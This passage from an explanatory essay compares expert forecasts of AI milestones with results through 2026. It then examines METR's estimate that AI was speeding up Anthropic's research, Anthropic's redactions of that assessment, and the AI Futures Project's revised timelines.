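People also disagree about how much the error matters. The question was one of 18, and the researchers say their main findings have other support. That is fair for most of them, but the 23% was their most direct evidence that experts expect less progress than the heads of AI companies do. The corrected figure still suggests experts expect few of their colleagues to see rapid progress by 2030, but it doesn't give a probability. The 2026 AGI question avoids this confusion because it asks how likely a majority is rather than how large the vote will be.

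## How earlier forecasts compare with what happened

Nobody can yet check researchers' opinions on whether superhuman AI is possible, but some forecasts about nearer milestones can now be compared with what happened. ESPAI respondents have a mixed record on these, and they expected far slower progress in mathematics than occurred. Experts on the LEAP panel have since underestimated progress on several benchmarks. These underestimates are evidence against claims that a particular obstacle was about to stop progress, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI will reach a limit later.

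### Six milestones from ESPAI

AI Impacts also asks ESPAI respondents about dozens of milestones narrower than HLMI or full automation of labor. The table lists six of them, with the year by which the respondents' combined forecast gave each a 50% chance and the year in which an AI system seems to have reached it. The 2016 dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and the 2023 date from Grace and colleagues. The 2024 date comes from the writer Benjamin Todd's comparison of forecasts with results, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

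| Milestone | Survey | 50% likely by | Apparently reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Not by 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2050 | 2025 |
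| Download and fine-tune a language model without help | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | 2026 or earlier |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics | 2024 | 2054 | 2026, if the proof holds |

Each date in the last column involves some judgement. The poker program Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker in 2019. It played at the level of people who win at the World Series of Poker, though it never entered. For laundry, one of the fastest research robots of 2022 still took nearly two minutes to smooth and fold a garment, much slower than a shop worker. For the essay, OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had earned the top score on the Advanced Placement US History exam, which includes essays.

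The Putnam is a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human entrant scored 90. DeepSeek arranged the marking itself, and the problems had been public for almost a year. The fine-tuning verdict is based on Conitzer's experiment, in which an AI system trained a small language model from a single request. He asked for a model trained from scratch, so the experiment doesn't exactly match the forecast, but fine-tuning an existing model is usually easier.

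The last verdict is the least certain. Todd says that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, but that formal validation could take several years. He also reports that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October, and some of those may be old and important enough to count even if the proof fails.

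The table is biased towards showing that researchers expect AI too late, because a forecast for 2050 can already have been proved wrong by an early arrival but not yet by a late one. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of twenty milestones a 10% chance of arriving by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2050. About two will have arrived by now. A list of only the settled cases would show two forecasts that were more than twenty years too late and none that were too early.

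A fairer test uses only the three milestones in the table that were forecast for 2026 or earlier. Respondents were about right on poker, but they expected the laundry milestone too early and the essay milestone three years too late.

The two errors about mathematics are still too large to dismiss, because someone who thinks a milestone is 50% likely by 2054 will usually give it a very small chance of arriving within two years. But the errors aren't independent, since the same advances in training models to reason probably explain both results.

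The mathematics result also bears on why respondents expect HLMI before narrower achievements. In the 2024 survey they gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042, twelve years before the mathematics problem. If the proof holds, they had the order wrong, because machines still can't do every task better than people, and their date for the more specific mathematics question was much too late. This is a reason to doubt the very late dates for full automation of labor, although mathematics may be unusual because a computer can check a proof.

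### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

The Forecasting Research Institute has found a similar error in its own panel, LEAP. The panel's median expert predicted a score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. An AI system has reached 33%, but on an earlier set of problems, which may be easier and which the model is more likely to have seen in training. The institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

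Todd compared more groups on more questions. He joined LEAP as a forecaster in August 2025, and in October 2026 he compared the results so far with his own forecasts and those of the panel's experts, superforecasters and public. He also reviewed an article he wrote in March 2025 and predictions by the heads of AI companies. The table gives some of his comparisons. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

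| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

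(Todd's 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro and the institute's 33% may refer to different problems or difficulty levels. Both are far above what the experts expected.)

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both benchmarks, but his forecasts were still much too low. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts did somewhat better. He thinks company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. He suggests that when leaders promised something within six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have been a good forecast.

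His treatment of the company leaders is the weakest part of the comparison. Panelists answered fixed questions with numbers, whereas company leaders chose what to predict and often used loose terms, so whether their predictions came true is largely open to interpretation. A six-month forecast that comes true after eighteen months is also wrong by a factor of three. If a panelist had forecast eighteen months for something that took six, it would probably have counted as a serious underestimate of the pace of progress.

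In October, Todd also scored forecasts for the end of 2026. By then a forecast could already have proved too low, but not yet too high. He admits that his own median forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of the leading AI companies may turn out too high. The benchmark questions overlap heavily, since a model that gets better at reasoning will improve on mathematics, programming and long tasks together. Five misses caused by one advance are therefore much weaker evidence than five with unrelated causes.

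The forecasters underestimated what AI systems could do in tests, but Todd and most of the others correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

### Why forecasters missed

Todd says he erred because in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so he often picked a number halfway between the two. The faster trend continued. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, supports him on this. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

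Todd's other mistake was to think about benchmark scores in percentage points. He now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as the same size as one from 10% to 20%. That works for low scores, but no score can double past 50%. A more general version uses the odds of solving a problem, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If those odds triple every six months, a system that starts at 5% progresses like this:

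| Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months | 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 32% | 59% | 81% | 93% |

A forecaster who saw only the first two scores and added nine points every six months would predict 32% after eighteen months, but the score would be 59%. Her forecast would be 27 points too low because she misjudged the shape of the curve, even if she had no false beliefs about obstacles.

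The same curve can also make progress look slower than it is. The score rises by 27 points between months 12 and 18 but by only 12 between months 24 and 30, although the odds triple both times. An observer could easily mistake that slowdown for a sign that the technology has reached a limit, when it happens because the test has few problems left that the system can't do.

### What the errors show about limits

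Fast progress is strong evidence against a limit only if the limit would already have slowed progress. Suppose a researcher considers three possibilities at the start of 2025: AI is about to hit a limit, it faces a limit further on that still prevents superhuman AI, or it faces no such limit. She then sees two years of unexpectedly fast progress. To update her beliefs, she multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing such progress if that possibility is true, then scales the results so they add up to 100%.

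| Possibility | Starting probability | Chance of fast progress if true | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit is close | 30% | 10% | 7% |
| A limit lies further on | 20% | 60% | 27% |
| No limit | 50% | 60% | 67% |

Her total belief in a limit falls from 50% to about 33%, almost entirely because she has given up on a nearby one. Her belief in a more distant limit rises, because the fast progress was just as likely with a distant limit as with none. She could reasonably avoid that increase only if she thought fast progress now made later obstacles less likely, for example by giving researchers better tools for overcoming them.

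How much later results count against a sceptic depends on how precisely the sceptic described the obstacle. The results of 2026 count heavily against anyone who said in early 2025 that language models would never do original mathematics. Neither Russell's argument about circuits without loops nor Thorstad's about falling returns includes a benchmark score at which progress should stop. Better benchmark results weaken such arguments a little, mainly by showing that the obstacle has not yet had much effect.

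The type of task also matters. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro consist of problems whose answers a computer can check, so progress on them provides little evidence about work that can't be checked quickly, such as running a clinical trial or managing a hospital. The laundry forecast shows that researchers can be too optimistic about physical tasks while they are too pessimistic about intellectual ones.

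This record is a good reason to distrust researchers who are confident that a specific ability is decades away, especially in mathematics or programming. It is much weaker evidence of how well they judge whether any method could produce superhuman AI, since nobody has been able to test that.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Benchmark progress doesn't reveal whether AI is causing its own acceleration, which is the question behind an intelligence explosion. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is the most detailed outside evidence on this. METR relied on an index that Anthropic uses to combine scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

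Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall judgement that the pace in October 2026 could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. The latter figure may be lower because Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which is easier than developing more capable models than anyone else has.

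The result also depends heavily on three unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and thought that other causes played a large part in late 2025. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. This is reasoning by elimination, so it could be wrong if METR overlooked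 an alternative, and readers can't see most of the evidence METR used to rule out the ones it considered.

### What Anthropic removed

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The full version ran to about 100 pages.

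McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious argument, because a method that speeds up one company would probably speed up others. It also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, since the company has competitors and a stock-market launch planned for the same month. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

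The redactions matter most for the question of limits, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks and nobody else can judge how close any of them might be. METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress within twelve months. If that is right, it counts against the obstacles that Field's interviewees raised most often, at least for those twelve months. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and said it was not confident in its assessment.

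### Productive staff and faster progress

Anthropic's staff report productivity gains much larger than METR's estimate. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing.

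The same people also report different productivity gains depending on the measure. In another survey of people who use AI tools at work, published the same month, METR (2026) found that the median reported gain was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for the value of the work. Someone who writes code three times as fast may spend some of the time saved on less valuable code.

Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He acknowledges that coding is only part of research, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

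Even a correct figure for staff productivity would overstate the speed of progress, because research also needs compute. Suppose the pace of research depends equally on labour $L$ and compute for experiments $C$:

$$\text{pace} = \sqrt{L \times C}$$

If each researcher does twice as much work and compute stays the same, progress is only 1.4 times as fast. To make progress 1.7 times as fast, researchers would have to be almost three times as productive. By the same formula, a 12-fold gain in productivity would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, well above METR's estimate. Either the staff overestimate their gains or labour matters less than the formula assumes.

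### Did Anthropic and METR disagree?

Anthropic has set itself a threshold for extra safeguards, which Rodriguez describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Less than two months later, METR estimated it at about 2 times.

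Much of the difference comes from when each estimate was made and which models it included. Anthropic's system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of about 1.7, and METR's was higher because it also included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The ranges also overlap, so a true value of 1.8 would fit both METR's estimate and "at least 1.5" while remaining below the threshold.

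METR's estimate of about 2 covers acceleration from every cause, but the threshold counts only the part due to AI. The index figure of 1.9 means progress is 90% faster than before. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. By that calculation, Anthropic had not quite reached its threshold even in October.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's staff were not unanimous. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic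 had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within the team about the estimates.

None of these figures shows that the feedback loop can sustain itself, with each improvement arriving sooner than the last. A company that doubles its pace and stays there has had a large one-off gain, whereas in an explosion its pace would keep rising, to four times the original and then eight. The index covers only about a year of faster progress, which is too short to distinguish reliably between the two.

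On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published further METR evidence, this time from public models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to the paper's full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure", which will make it harder to tell a one-off gain from continuing acceleration.

### The AI Futures Project changes its forecast

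The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, responded to METR's estimate within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

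The forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human ones without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

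They estimated these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles gave late 2027, and extending the trend in staff's own reports of their productivity gave mid-2028. They also kept only the simulated futures from their existing model that matched METR's figure, and the median date in those was February 2027. When they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, the dates were later.

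The agreement between these methods offers limited reassurance, because most of them extend recent trends at one company, and those trends can't show an obstacle that has not yet had an effect. Keeping only the matching futures is also questionable, because a model that gave less than a 4% chance to something that seems to have happened may be wrong in ways that also affect its later predictions. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and say they could not reach strong conclusions about it.

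The revision depends heavily on METR's central estimate, which the forecasters name as their biggest source of evidence. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast, the bottom of METR's range, and AI still accounted for 80% of the speed-up, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

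The revision is a careful judgement by people who follow the evidence closely, but it adds little independent evidence to METR's. Unlike most forecasts about superhuman AI, it can soon be checked. If no company has a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the forecasters will have been too optimistic.
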